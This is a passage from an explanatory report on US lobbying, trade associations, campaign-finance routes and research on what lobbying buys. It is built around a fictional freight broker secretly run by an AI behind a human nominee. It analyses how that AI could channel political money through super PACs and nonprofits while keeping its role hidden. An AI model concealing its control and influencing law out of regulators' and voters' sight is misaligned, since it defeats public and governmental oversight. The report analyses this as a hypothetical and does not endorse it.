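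If the bill becomes law, the Department of Transportation has to write the detailed rule. Congress may have required a person who "supervises" the system without defining the word. Pellworth's nominee would qualify if the rule only requires supervisors to receive a monthly report, but not if it requires them to understand the system and have authority to change its decisions. A favourable definition could therefore be worth as much to Pellworth as the exemption.

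Agencies publish proposed rules and invite written comments, which an AI can draft and file. Lobbyists also meet agency officials, and GAO estimates that about half of quarterly lobbying reports list contact with a federal agency. A leader of Brownstein Hyatt's lobbying practice told Bloomberg Government that lobbying moved from Congress to the Treasury and other agencies after the 2025 tax law passed.

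Lobbyists can also return to Congress for help with an agency. The political scientists Hall and Miler argue that lobbyists do the work that lets friendly legislators intervene in an agency's decision. Because intervening takes effort, the agency can read it as a warning that ignoring the legislator could lead to an investigation or sanctions.

### Exchange, information and subsidy

Researchers disagree about why lobbying and trade associations produce influence, and their theories make different predictions for a company that has money but no voters, employees or history.

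In exchange theory, lobbying is an unspoken trade, usually of campaign money for votes. An explicit deal would be bribery, and no court would enforce it, so either side can take what it was given and do nothing in return. In some versions of the theory, long relationships solve this problem because each side wants to keep trading.

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, list several facts that the exchange theory struggles to explain. Groups give most to legislators who already agree with them. Think tanks with no campaign money to offer still get plenty of meetings. Contributions also look far too small to buy votes. One study they review estimated that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by just $180. This last objection is weaker now than in 2006, because it rests on contributions, which federal law caps, and since 2010 companies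 have been able to make independent expenditures of any size.

If the exchange theory is right, Pellworth should do well despite its lack of voters and employees, because legislators want its money. Its lack of history would be a problem, though, since nobody could know whether it keeps its side of a bargain. It might have to pay first and hope to get something in return.

According to the information theory, lobbyists change legislators' minds by telling them things they do not know, such as how a bill would affect their district. Since lobbyists have a reason to distort the truth, legislators have to decide whom to believe. Awad and Minaudier (2025), in *Persuasive lobbying and the value of connections*, note that powerful policymakers such as committee chairs pass on what interest groups tell them. In some models surveyed in *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025), groups contribute money to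 win scarce time with a policymaker and then use that time to inform.

Hall and Deardorff's main objection is that if lobbyists wanted to change minds, they should concentrate on undecided legislators, but they spend most of their time with firm allies.

On this theory, Pellworth starts at a disadvantage. It has no workforce in anyone's district, and no legislator has dealt with it before. But it has records of what thousands of loads cost to move. A committee's staff could check those figures against other data, so legislators would give them more weight than Pellworth's word. The theory therefore predicts that Pellworth will persuade legislators only when its evidence is easy to check.

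Hall and Deardorff propose a third theory, the legislative subsidy. Legislators care about many issues and have too few staff to work on them all. A lobbyist gives an ally free research, political intelligence and labour, so the ally can do more of what they already wanted to do. On this view, lobbying usually doesn't change legislators' opinions.

Suppose an ally's office has 100 staff hours a week and spends 20 of them on freight. A lobbyist subsidizes the office by handing over freight work that would have taken its staff ten hours, so the office can now do 110 hours' worth of work. If its priorities stay the same, it will put 22 hours' worth into freight, two more than before, and the other eight hours it gained will go to other issues.

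Hall and Deardorff think real lobbying is closer to a matching grant, because a draft amendment achieves little until the legislator's own staff work on it. If the lobbyist adds an hour of work for every staff hour, the office's 20 hours produce 40 hours' worth of freight work. Because each staff hour now achieves twice as much on freight, the office may move staff onto it from other issues.

The theory predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially effective ones such as committee leaders. They will not lobby opponents, who have no use for free research that supports the other side. This fits the evidence on whom lobbyists meet and explains why think tanks get meetings.

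It also suits Pellworth in one respect, because a company needs no voters or employees to supply good research, and an AI could produce a lot of it cheaply. But the subsidy only makes existing allies more active. Many legislators already dislike new registration duties, so Pellworth could help them weaken the freight bill. Pellworth would find few legislators who already want a law letting AIs run companies in their own right, so it would have much more trouble getting one started.

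Hall and Deardorff assume that legislators can tell what a group wants because the group has publicly committed itself to positions in past testimony, reports and press releases. Pellworth has no such record, and it has a motive it cannot admit. They also warn that lying can ruin a lobbyist, so Pellworth's lobbyists would be risking their careers on statements they could not easily check.

Hiring a well-known firm partly solves this problem. Hirsch, Kang and colleagues, in *Lobbyists as Gatekeepers*, model lobbyists who earn a politician's trust by being selective about which clients they bring. Richert, Feor and Long (2018), in *Who Uses Commercial Lobbying Firms*, also find evidence that commercial lobbyists increase the number of groups a politician can trust. The firm's decision whether to accept Pellworth is therefore one of the few points where someone has a professional reason to ask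 who runs the company. But Hirsch and colleagues find that a lobbyist's profit motive undermines this screening, so the screening may work worst when a client offers far more than the usual fee.

Of the three theories, the subsidy theory seems to explain work on legislation best, but it explains the 2025 boom in lobbying the White House less well. Miller Strategies earned $4.7 million per lobbyist that year, while Cornerstone Government Affairs, which had slightly higher total revenue, earned about $613,000 per lobbyist, according to Bloomberg Government. Miller's clients were probably paying for access to a small circle of decision-makers, since they would hardly pay more than seven times as much per lobbyist for hours of research. A new company can buy that access as easily as an old one, at least while the same people are in power.

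### What a trade association adds

A trade association can supply the reputation and local presence that Pellworth lacks. Suppose Pellworth joins the Freight Brokers' Council, a fictional association with 300 members spread across most states. When the Council's staff visit a representative, they can name brokers in the district and say how many people those brokers employ. The representative hears the view of an industry rather than that of one unfamiliar company.

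Members of a trade association also share lobbyists that few of them could afford alone. The US Chamber of Commerce has 95 in-house lobbyists, according to Legis1, and the drug makers' association, PhRMA, uses 42 outside lobbying firms.

An association's staff often draft its positions, which a committee of members' representatives revises and the board approves. Associations tend to seek consensus because unhappy members can leave, as Apple left the Chamber in 2009 over climate policy. Pellworth would therefore have to present its exemption as good for small brokers in general. That might not be difficult, since small brokers would save money on compliance too.

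A member that does the committee's research and drafting can have more influence than its vote suggests. Committee representatives have jobs at their own companies and may not read every draft. If Pellworth brings a finished cost study and a page of proposed text, the committee may well start from that page. Hall and Deardorff's idea of lobbying as a subsidy applies here too, except that the association's staff are the ones short of time. Pellworth would still need a person to attend the meetings and answer questions from competitors who know the freight business.

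Money can also buy formal power. Dues usually rise with a member's revenue, and some associations give extra votes or reserved board seats to members who pay more. Suppose the Council collects $12 million a year in dues, $600,000 of it from Pellworth. Pellworth would have a third of 1% of the votes if each member had one vote, but 5%, or 15 times as many, if votes were proportional to dues. If one AI controlled ten member companies, it would have ten votes under the equal rule. Under the proportional rule, splitting the same dues among ten companies would gain it no extra votes.

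The public may never learn where the Council's position came from. The Council reports its lobbying under its own name, with one total for all its members, and its committee papers are private. According to GAO, it has to identify a member separately only if that member contributes more than $5,000 to the lobbying in a quarter and actively helps plan, supervise or control it. Even then, the Council can generally skip this disclosure if it lists the member on its website, unless the member runs all or a major part of the lobbying. An outsider could see that Pellworth belongs to the Council but not that it wrote the exemption.

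Companies commonly join trade associations, partly so that they can take unpopular positions without annoying customers or regulators. Watchdogs therefore sometimes combine companies' lobbying spending with that of their associations. For example, Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) found that 11 technology companies and their associations spent a combined $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. But such a total cannot show which member was behind which position.

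### Following $2 million

Pellworth's AI sets aside $2 million of its $10 million political budget for the freight bill. It pays $600,000 to one lobbying firm and $1.4 million to the Council. The bill moves unusually fast that year.

| Quarter | Lobbying firm | Council | What happens | People Pellworth needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $120,000 | $150,000 | Pellworth hires the firm, joins the Council and gets its first meetings | The firm's partners, a company contact, congressional staff |
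| Second | $180,000 | $450,000 | The Council backs the exemption and a legislator agrees to offer it | The Council's committee and board, a sponsor |
| Third | $180,000 | $500,000 | The House committee holds a hearing and votes | A witness, a majority of the committee |
| Fourth | $120,000 | $300,000 | Congress passes the bill and the department starts on the rule | Agency officials, legislators willing to contact them |

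The firm's quarterly reports list Pellworth as the client and show what it paid. Pellworth pays an average of $150,000 a quarter, about three times what a typical client pays. That makes it an important account, though a modest one by the standards of large companies.

The Council's money is harder to follow. Pellworth pays it $150,000 a quarter in dues, plus $800,000 over the year into a special fund for the freight bill. Suppose the Council spends 30% of its dues and all of the fund on lobbying. In the third quarter, $45,000 of Pellworth's dues and $350,000 from the fund would pay for lobbying, but the Council's report would include this $395,000 in a single total. Over the year, $980,000 of Pellworth's money would pay for lobbying through the Council, more than Pellworth paid its own firm.

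Pellworth would lose this anonymity if it planned or directed a major part of the Council's lobbying, because the Council would then have to name it, whatever the Council's website said. Pellworth would attract less attention by bringing a good draft to the committee and letting the Council's staff run the campaign, but the staff might then trade away its exemption for something the other members wanted more.

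None of the people in the table would need to know that an AI made Pellworth's decisions, but some, especially the lobbyists, would have a good chance of finding out. When a committee offers a compromise an hour before a vote, the lobbyists have to call the client for an answer. The nominee could pass the question to the AI and read out the reply. But a lobbyist who asked why the company preferred a later start date to a higher revenue limit might notice that the nominee had no idea.

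## How does company money reach elections, and where does the source disappear from view?

Company money can legally reach a US federal election by four main routes. A company can buy advertisements in its own name, give to a super PAC, give to a nonprofit that buys advertisements, or give to a nonprofit that funds a super PAC. None of these routes has a dollar limit. Viewers see the company's name in its own advertisements and can find it in the filings of a super PAC it gives to directly. When the money goes through a nonprofit, public records usually name the nonprofit but not the company.

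Pellworth Freight, the fictional broker run by an AI behind a nominee, has spent $2 million of its $10 million political budget lobbying on a bill that would make brokers name a human supervisor. It has $8 million left for elections. The fictional Senator Dunmore, who supports the bill, is running for re-election. In this example, Pellworth has chosen to be taxed as a corporation, so it may not contribute to any federal candidate.

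### Advertising in the company's own name

Pellworth begins by spending $1 million on radio and television advertisements that end with the words "Vote against Senator Dunmore". These are independent expenditures, which federal contractors and foreign nationals may not make, according to the FEC's *Making independent expenditures*. If Pellworth moved cargo for the army under a federal contract, it could not pay for these advertisements.

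The law calls an appeal like "Vote against Senator Dunmore" *express advocacy*. An advertisement qualifies if it uses explicit words, such as "Smith for Congress" or "reject the incumbent", or if a reasonable person could only interpret it as a call to vote for or against a candidate. The advertiser's intent is irrelevant, so the FEC would not have to work out what Pellworth's AI was trying to achieve.

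Each advertisement must give Pellworth's full name and an address, telephone number or website, and must state that no candidate authorised it. On radio and television, a company representative must also say that Pellworth is responsible for the message. The company must report its spending quarterly. According to the FEC's *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*, it must also file within two days each time it spends another $10,000 on an election, and deadlines are shorter in the last weeks of a campaign. The reports list the candidate, the amount, the date and the business that received the money. Someone must sign them, but Pellworth's nominee could do so without stating who chose to buy the advertisements.

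This is the most visible route, and large companies have generally avoided election spending that the public can trace to them. Weissman (2026), in *The Corporate Spending Surge*, suggests they feared that spending against candidates would push those candidates to take tougher positions against them. Pellworth also risks attention from reporters, who might ask why a freight broker cares so much about one senator and request an interview with its manager.

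### What counts as coordination

The FEC uses a three-part test to decide whether Pellworth has coordinated its advertisements with the campaign of Dunmore's opponent. The test covers who pays for an advertisement, what it contains and how the two sides have dealt with each other. An advertisement that meets all three parts is coordinated and counts as a contribution to the candidate. It would be illegal for Pellworth to make that contribution.

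Pellworth meets the first part by paying for the advertisement. It meets the second by using express advocacy, but an advertisement without express advocacy could also meet it if it named a Senate candidate and ran in that candidate's state within 90 days of the election. People usually argue about the third part, which covers an advertisement that the campaign requested, or that Pellworth suggested and the campaign agreed to. It also covers an advertisement if the campaign was closely involved in choosing its content, audience or timing, or if the two sides substantially discussed the campaign's plans or needs. The two sides do not need to have reached an agreement.

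Pellworth's AI may study everything the campaign has published, because the FEC makes an exception for public information. Pellworth's lobbyists are a bigger risk, because they talk to politicians all year and the coordination test covers conversations with a company's agents. A lobbyist may safely ask Dunmore's opponent for a view on the freight bill. But if the candidate adds that the campaign can't afford radio in the north of the state, the lobbyist tells Pellworth, and Pellworth then buys radio time there, the advertisement is probably coordinated.

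Shared suppliers can cause the same problem. If Pellworth's advertising agency worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days and uses what it learned there, the advertisement may count as coordinated, unless the agency kept the two teams apart under a written policy. The same rule might apply to an AI provider that served both Pellworth and the campaign, if its system passed the campaign's plans to Pellworth. If the two only used the same public chatbot separately, no information would pass between them.

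Political parties now have much more freedom than companies to coordinate their spending with candidates. On 30 June 2026, in *NRSC v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). The ruling changes little for companies directly. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination* notes that it does not affect how much individuals and political committees may give to parties, and companies still may not give parties money from their own funds for federal campaigns.

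The indirect effects could be larger. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) predicts that large donors will give more to parties, because an individual may give a national party committee $44,300 a year but a candidate only $3,500 per election. A company can take part through a corporate PAC, a fund of voluntary donations from its managers and shareholders. A PAC would be of little use to Pellworth, whose only manager earns a modest salary.

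The Court also repeated that only preventing corruption, narrowly defined as the exchange of money for official action, can justify limits on campaign money. Covington thinks this weakens the ban on gifts from federal contractors to super PACs. In June the FEC had too few commissioners to issue binding rules or advisory opinions, so companies could not get an official answer about the ban.

### Giving to a super PAC

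Pellworth gives $3 million to Keep Freight Moving, a fictional super PAC that is also running advertisements against Dunmore. Companies may make such gifts, according to a note in the Code of Federal Regulations, but the bans on foreign nationals and, for now, on contractors still apply. The super PAC may not coordinate with the campaign, and neither may Pellworth when it runs its own advertisements.

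Viewers see only the name Keep Freight Moving. To find Pellworth, they have to look up the super PAC's reports, which must itemise donors who give more than $200, according to PolicyRisk. A super PAC has to report large advertising purchases within 48 hours, as the FEC's *48-hour reports* explains, but it reports its donors only monthly or quarterly, with an extra report shortly before the election. If Pellworth gives in the last 20 days of the campaign, its name will not appear until after the vote.

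Companies now spend much more through this route. They put $737 million into the 2026 midterms, according to Public Citizen's *Corporations Pour Record-Smashing $737 Million Into 2026 Midterms* (2026). That is 60% more than in the 2024 presidential cycle, four times the previous midterm record, and 40% of everything companies have reported spending since *Citizens United* in 2010. For comparison, outside groups of all kinds had spent nearly $2 billion by early October, according to McCreary's *Outside Groups Have Spent Nearly $2 Billion on Campaigns This Election Cycle* (2026).

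Cryptocurrency, online betting and large technology companies gave $391 million of the $737 million in corporate political spending, according to Common Dreams' *Corporate Political Spending Hits $737 Million in 2026 Midterms* (2026). MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, received 19% of all the corporate money. By the end of March, when the total was $517 million, cryptocurrency companies had given $189 million, technology and AI companies $60 million, and betting companies $46 million, according to Claypool's *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (2026). The largest corporate donor in those industries was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, with $51.65 million.

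Public Citizen campaigns against corporate election spending, but its count comes from federal filings and is more likely to be too low than too high. It covers gifts of at least $5,000 from for-profit companies to super PACs and hybrid committees, which combine a super PAC with an ordinary political committee. It leaves out money that goes through nonprofits and money reported only in state filings, such as $65 million that Meta was spending on super PACs in state politics.

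The public may not learn much from a company's name in a filing. In Claypool's list of companies that gave MAGA Inc. at least $1 million, two have "Unknown / Private" as their line of business. Pellworth would look more ordinary than those two because it has a real business arranging freight.

### Giving to a nonprofit that advertises

Pellworth's next $2 million goes to the Open Roads Alliance, a fictional social welfare nonprofit that is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. Anyone may give any amount to such a group, though federal contractors and foreign nationals may give only if their money is not for elections.

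Tax law limits what the Alliance may do with the money. The tax code requires a social welfare group to operate "exclusively" for social welfare, but under a 1959 regulation quoted in the Federal Register (2013), it need only do so "primarily". Campaigning for or against candidates does not count as social welfare, but the IRS, the federal tax authority, lets these groups do some of it as long as it is not their primary activity. According to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), they may also lobby without limit, and trade associations such as Pellworth's Freight Brokers' Council have the same freedoms.

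No statute sets how much campaigning a social welfare group may do. IRS training materials suggested that social welfare should make up at least 51% of a group's activity, according to Bond Case Briefs' *EO Training Materials Suggest 51 Percent Threshold for Social Welfare Activity* (2014). If the IRS measured activity by spending alone, a group with a budget of $10 million could put $4.9 million into campaigns. It might owe tax, but only on the smaller of its political spending and its investment income, so a group without investments would owe almost nothing.

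The limit would not constrain Pellworth much, because Pellworth also wants lobbying and *issue advertising*, which discusses a policy without expressly urging a vote, such as "Call Senator Dunmore and tell her to stop burying truckers in paperwork." Such an advertisement is not an independent expenditure under election law, but the IRS may still count it as campaigning, depending on factors such as its timing and whether it targets voters in a close race.

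This distinction largely decides whether the public sees Pellworth's name. If the Alliance's advertisements say "Vote against Senator Dunmore", it has to report them and name its larger donors. The FEC used to require only the names of donors who had given for the specific advertisement being reported, so someone who gave for election advertising in general could stay anonymous. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, complained in 2012 that the nonprofit Crossroads GPS had named none of the donors behind its advertisements. The FEC's commissioners split three to three on whether to investigate, and the group went to court.

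A district court struck down the FEC's disclosure rule in 2018 and an appeals court agreed two years later, according to the FEC's *Appeals court affirms invalidation of disclosure rule in Crossroads GPS v. CREW* (2020). The appeals court read the statute as requiring a nonprofit that makes independent expenditures to name everyone who gives it more than $200 to influence elections.

Many nonprofits responded by changing their advertisements. Whiteford's *DC Court of Appeals Affirms District Court Decision* reports that almost all the tax-exempt groups concerned about donor confidentiality had avoided independent expenditures since 2018. The watchdog's court victory may therefore have revealed few new donors' names to the public.

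Some issue advertising has its own disclosure rules. A broadcast, cable or satellite advertisement is an *electioneering communication* if it names a federal candidate, runs within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary, and can reach at least 50,000 people in the candidate's state or district. The advertisement must identify who paid for it, and the group must report once it spends more than $10,000 a year on such advertisements, according to the FEC's *Making electioneering communications*. But an incorporated nonprofit must name only the donors who gave to further such advertisements. Online advertisements do not count as electioneering communications.

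If the Alliance runs its advertisement about paperwork on television in October, the public will see the Alliance's name on the screen and in a report to the FEC. Pellworth's name will appear in neither if it gave money for the group's general work.

### The 2020 tax rule

The Alliance's tax return will not reveal Pellworth either. The return is public, including a schedule on political activity, but federal law bars the IRS from releasing the names of donors to a social welfare nonprofit. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* suggests that this relative anonymity may help explain why social welfare groups and trade associations have become much more involved in campaigns.

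Until 2018, social welfare nonprofits and trade associations had to give the IRS, in confidence, the name and address of everyone who donated $5,000 or more in a year. The Treasury and the IRS dropped the requirement that year, but a federal court in Montana set the change aside in 2019 because they had not asked for public comment. The agencies then proposed the change, received 8,387 comments and made it final in May 2020, according to the IRS's *Guidance Under Section 6033 Regarding the Reporting Requirements of Exempt Organizations* (2020). These groups now only have to keep donors' names in their own records, while charities and political organisations still have to report them to the IRS.

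The IRS used to receive a list of each group's large donors every year, but now it has to ask for one. The IRS (2020) said that this change would "have no effect on transparency", because the public had never been able to see the names. That is true of the public, but the IRS now needs a reason to suspect a particular group before it asks for the list.

The public version of the return may still show the size of each large gift, so someone who read the Alliance's return might learn that an unnamed donor gave it $2 million. With the usual extension, the 2026 return would not be due until November 2027, a year after the election.

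### Giving to a nonprofit that funds a super PAC

The last $2 million goes to Commerce Forward, another fictional social welfare nonprofit. Commerce Forward spends $6 million that year, including $2.5 million given to a super PAC called the Heartland Voters Fund. The super PAC's advertisements carry its own name and its reports list Commerce Forward as the donor, but Pellworth appears in neither.

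The gift to the super PAC counts as campaigning for tax purposes. It makes up 42% of Commerce Forward's spending, so campaigning stays below half of the total. Pellworth supplied a third of the group's money, so its proportional share of the $2.5 million gift is about $830,000, but an outsider could not work this out from the public record. If Commerce Forward had no other donors, it could not pass on everything Pellworth gave it without risking its tax exemption.

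Commerce Forward also has to decide for itself how to use the money. If Pellworth gave it on the condition that the group pass it to the super PAC, Commerce Forward would probably be a straw donor, which is illegal. Proving that would depend on what the two organisations told each other, and perhaps on the records of Pellworth's AI.

| Route | Amount | Name in the advertisement | Where Pellworth's name appears |
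|---|---|---|---|
| Its own advertising | $1 million | Pellworth Freight | In the advertisement and, within days, in FEC reports |
| Super PAC | $3 million | Keep Freight Moving | In the super PAC's reports, possibly after the election |
| Nonprofit running issue advertisements | $2 million | Open Roads Alliance | In private records only |
| Nonprofit funding a super PAC | $2 million | Heartland Voters Fund | In private records only |

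Someone who searched the FEC's database for Pellworth would find $4 million, half of what the company gave. A voter who only watched the advertisements would connect the company with $1 million. Neither would learn that an AI chose where the money went, because federal election reports do not cover how a company makes its decisions.

### Two networks in the AI industry

Political networks often combine several of these routes. The AI industry has two prominent networks, both directed by people. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors in the company. Public First was started a few months later to counter it, and says it supports tighter regulation than its rival does. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

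Each network has a super PAC for each party. Leading the Future has Think Big, which leans Democratic, and American Mission, which leans Republican, according to Everhem's *The Shadow War for Congress*. Public First has the Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and the Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Donors who care about a single issue can support friendly candidates in both parties' primaries without Republican voters seeing a name they know from Democratic advertisements. An AI-controlled company with no party loyalty would have the same reason to fund a network like this.

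The donors to Leading the Future's main super PAC are fairly easy to see. Claypool found that it had raised $75.1 million by the end of March, almost all of it from Andreessen Horowitz, which gave $50 million, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million.

Each network also has an attached nonprofit, Build American AI for Leading the Future and Public First Action for Public First, which does not have to name its donors in the same way. Anthropic's $20 million pledge to the Public First side is public because the company announced it. The pledge did not appear in FEC filings when Claypool checked in June. Sledge reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. Such a condition restricts how the gift is used, but the gift can still free a group to spend more of its other money on campaigns.

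Nonprofits also make it hard to say how much the industry has spent in total. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and wealthy individuals in the industry to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the midterms. The centre, which campaigns for stricter rules, could count only gifts that had become public.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate in New York, according to Sledge. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that by late October, Leading the Future had spent another $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left. The super PAC had also paid more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules. Knowing which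 businesses a super PAC pays helps outsiders check for coordination, because one sign of it is a supplier that also works for the campaign. If the reports list only a company a few weeks old, outsiders can't tell who made the advertisements or who else those suppliers work for.

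## How much does lobbying buy?

Lobbying usually buys a company a small change in the odds that a law will pass. That can still be a good investment, because one law may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the company. Published estimates of the return range from $220 for every dollar spent to nothing measurable, mainly because researchers have studied different things, from a single tax break to a random sample of the issues lobbyists were working on. Most of the evidence suggests that blocking a change is cheaper than getting one.

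### The 2004 tax holiday

The most widely quoted estimate of the return on lobbying, from *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009), is about $220 for each dollar spent, or 22,000%. It is based on a tax break Congress passed in October 2004, which gave companies a year to bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25% instead of the usual 35%. Ninety-three large multinationals spent $283 million lobbying for the tax break and saved more than $62 billion, according to Tax Research UK. The drugmaker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor (2009).

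The data behind this figure are unusually good, because companies had to disclose in their audited accounts how much money they brought home. The researchers also counted all the firms' tax lobbying, including on other tax questions, which if anything understates the return.

The calculation attributes every dollar saved to lobbying, which would be right only if the tax break had no chance without lobbying and was certain to pass with it. If lobbying raised the chance from 40% to 60%, the expected return would be a fifth as large, or $44 per dollar.

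The researchers also chose to study the tax holiday after the lobbying for it had succeeded. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether such a return is normal. The companies were also lucky in their timing. Corporate tax relief had little chance until the World Trade Organization ruled an American export subsidy illegal, and repealing the subsidy gave Congress about $50 billion to use on something else.

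Companies soon wanted a second tax holiday. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Cuts on Repatriation Earnings as Economic Stimulus* lists six bills from the 2011–12 Congress that proposed a lower rate on foreign profits, and companies were still lobbying for one in 2014. Congress had not passed a second holiday by then, so the return on that campaign, measured that year, would have been minus 100%.

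Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, re-examined the first tax holiday with a better method. A firm with a lot of money abroad will both lobby more and save more, so comparing the two amounts is weak evidence of what the lobbying achieved. They needed a factor that affected a firm's lobbying but not the profits it had to bring home, and chose the ideology of the member of Congress who had historically received the most money from the firm. They reasoned that a firm with a conservative ally has less persuading to do on taxes. For the median firm, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings, roughly a seventh of the earlier estimate.

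Chen and colleagues treat their figure as an upper bound, and even that may be too high. Any company with foreign profits could use the tax break whether or not it had lobbied, so it is hard to see how one firm's extra million in lobbying increased that firm's savings, except by making the bill slightly more likely to pass.

Studies that look beyond a single law can also produce startling estimates. *Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) compared American companies that publish their accounts and found that spending 1% more on lobbying appeared to lower a firm's effective tax rate by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points the next year. At the top of that range, a firm paying 35% could eliminate its tax by spending 22% more on lobbying. Lobbying may lower a firm's tax rate, but the estimate can't hold beyond very small changes in spending.

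### Why companies don't spend more

If lobbying and donations paid this well, companies should spend far more on them. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle about campaign money in 1972, and *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) returned to it. In the 2000 election, defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million, while the government bought about $134 billion of defence goods and services. The paper also cites an estimate that $192,000 in sugar industry contributions in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years.

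Investors normally put more money into a highly profitable investment until the returns fall. Yet 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no corporate PAC, and only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the legal limit.

Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that contributions buy very few votes. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of voting in Congress, and in about three out of four tests, contributions either had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes away from what donors wanted. They also tested House votes from 1978 to 1994, using the scores out of 100 that the US Chamber of Commerce gives legislators for voting its way. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs changed a score by at most 2 points, whereas electing someone from the other party changed it by more than 30. When they compared each legislator's scores across years, the effect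 of money disappeared. In their view, most campaign donors give for the same sort of reasons that people give to charity.

This evidence applies only partly to Pellworth, the fictional freight broker run by an AI. It is about campaign contributions, which Pellworth can't make to federal candidates, and it predates super PACs. It also covers only recorded votes. Most bills die without one, so the studies would miss a committee chair who dropped a clause as a favour.

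### When the richer side loses

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues studied how ordinary lobbying campaigns turn out. They asked Washington lobbyists to name the issue they had worked on most recently. They sampled busier organisations at a higher rate, so the resulting 98 issues give a fair picture of lobbyists' everyday work. The issues ranged from trade with China to what Medicaid pays social workers in nursing facilities. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, worked out who wanted what, and followed each issue for four years.

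Policy changed on only 41% of the issues. The side with more resources won about half the time, from 45% to 56% depending on whether the researchers counted lobbying budgets, campaign contributions or another resource. Having allies in mid-level government posts, such as committee chairs, helped more than any kind of money.

One campaign in the sample stalled despite having nearly 100 groups on its side, including consumer organisations, and no organised opponents. Telephone companies wanted to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. The House passed the bill in May 2000 with two votes against it, but the Senate had other priorities and never got to it. An attempt to attach it to a spending bill failed when the president vetoed that bill, and by the next Congress the budget surplus had gone.

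Despite these results, a company that stopped lobbying could end up worse off. Groups spend more when their opponents do, so two large budgets can cancel out even though either side would do worse if it stopped spending. Rich and poor groups also often work together, as they did on the phone tax, which makes any advantage of wealth hard to detect. The existing law on each issue also partly reflects earlier fights that wealthy groups may have won.

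The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests another way to reconcile the findings. A few entrenched groups at the top tend to get the policies they want, while everyone else's spending largely cancels out. A new company like Pellworth would not be in that top tier, though its trade association might be.

Baumgartner and colleagues interviewed lobbyists in government relations offices, who tend not to handle small regulatory matters. The researchers also acknowledge that a lobbyist with a secret project could have named a different one. Some of the work most useful to an AI-controlled company would be small, regulatory and secret, so the sample probably underrepresents it.

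### Small effects on large stakes

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, comes closest to explaining how lobbying can have very little effect on policy and still be profitable. The study covers 538 energy proposals in the 2007–08 Congress and treats the lobbying on them as a contest between four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables.

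The raw figures can't show how much lobbying helps a proposal, because coalitions choose to lobby on proposals that might pass. None of the 78 proposals that no coalition lobbied on became law, compared with 23% of those that all four lobbied on. Proposals with lobbyists on both sides even did better than those with only supporters, and the opposition is unlikely to be the reason.

Kang therefore built a model in which each coalition knows how much a proposal is worth to it and how likely the proposal is to pass, then decides whether to lobby and how much to spend. The best-fitting estimates implied that lobbying changed a proposal's chance of passing by an average of 0.05 percentage points, and by at most 0.4 points.

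The average net return was nevertheless between 137% and 152%, or a profit of about $1.40 on each dollar a coalition spent. Lobbying was this profitable because a coalition spent very little on the average proposal, which was worth more than $500 million to it. The coal coalition, for example, spent an average of about $290,000 per proposal it lobbied on, and the average proposal was worth about $800 million to it.

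Nobody can observe these values directly, so Kang inferred them by assuming that coalitions keep spending until another dollar would no longer pay for itself. If companies lobby partly out of habit, or because their lobbyists talk them into it, the true returns are lower. The study also covers only proposals that were introduced, so it misses any lobbying that kept an idea from being introduced. Bombardini and Trebbi write in *Empirical Models of Lobbying* that one of the main things researchers still can't measure properly is how lobbying affects which policies get chosen and advanced.

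### A worked example

The expected gain from lobbying is the change in the chance of an outcome multiplied by what that outcome is worth. Suppose Pellworth's future profits are worth $400 million today, and it would lose all of them if the bill on human supervisors became law. Cutting the bill's chances by one percentage point would then be worth $4 million. If Pellworth spent $2 million to do this, it would double its money, even though no outsider could tell that the odds had changed.

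Kang's estimates show how much such a change might cost. For a company that is alone in opposing a bill, the model gives the chance of passage as

p = π / (1 + βs^γ)

where π is the chance without any lobbying, s is the amount spent, and β and γ are constants estimated from the data. Since γ is less than 1, each extra dollar does less than the one before. Spending 45 times as much, $3 million instead of $66,000, only triples the effect. The effect is also proportional to π, so lobbying against a bill that was unlikely to pass anyway achieves little.

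The table applies the estimates to Pellworth. The last two rows are about a different bill, which would let AIs run companies openly. That bill is also assumed to be worth $400 million to Pellworth.

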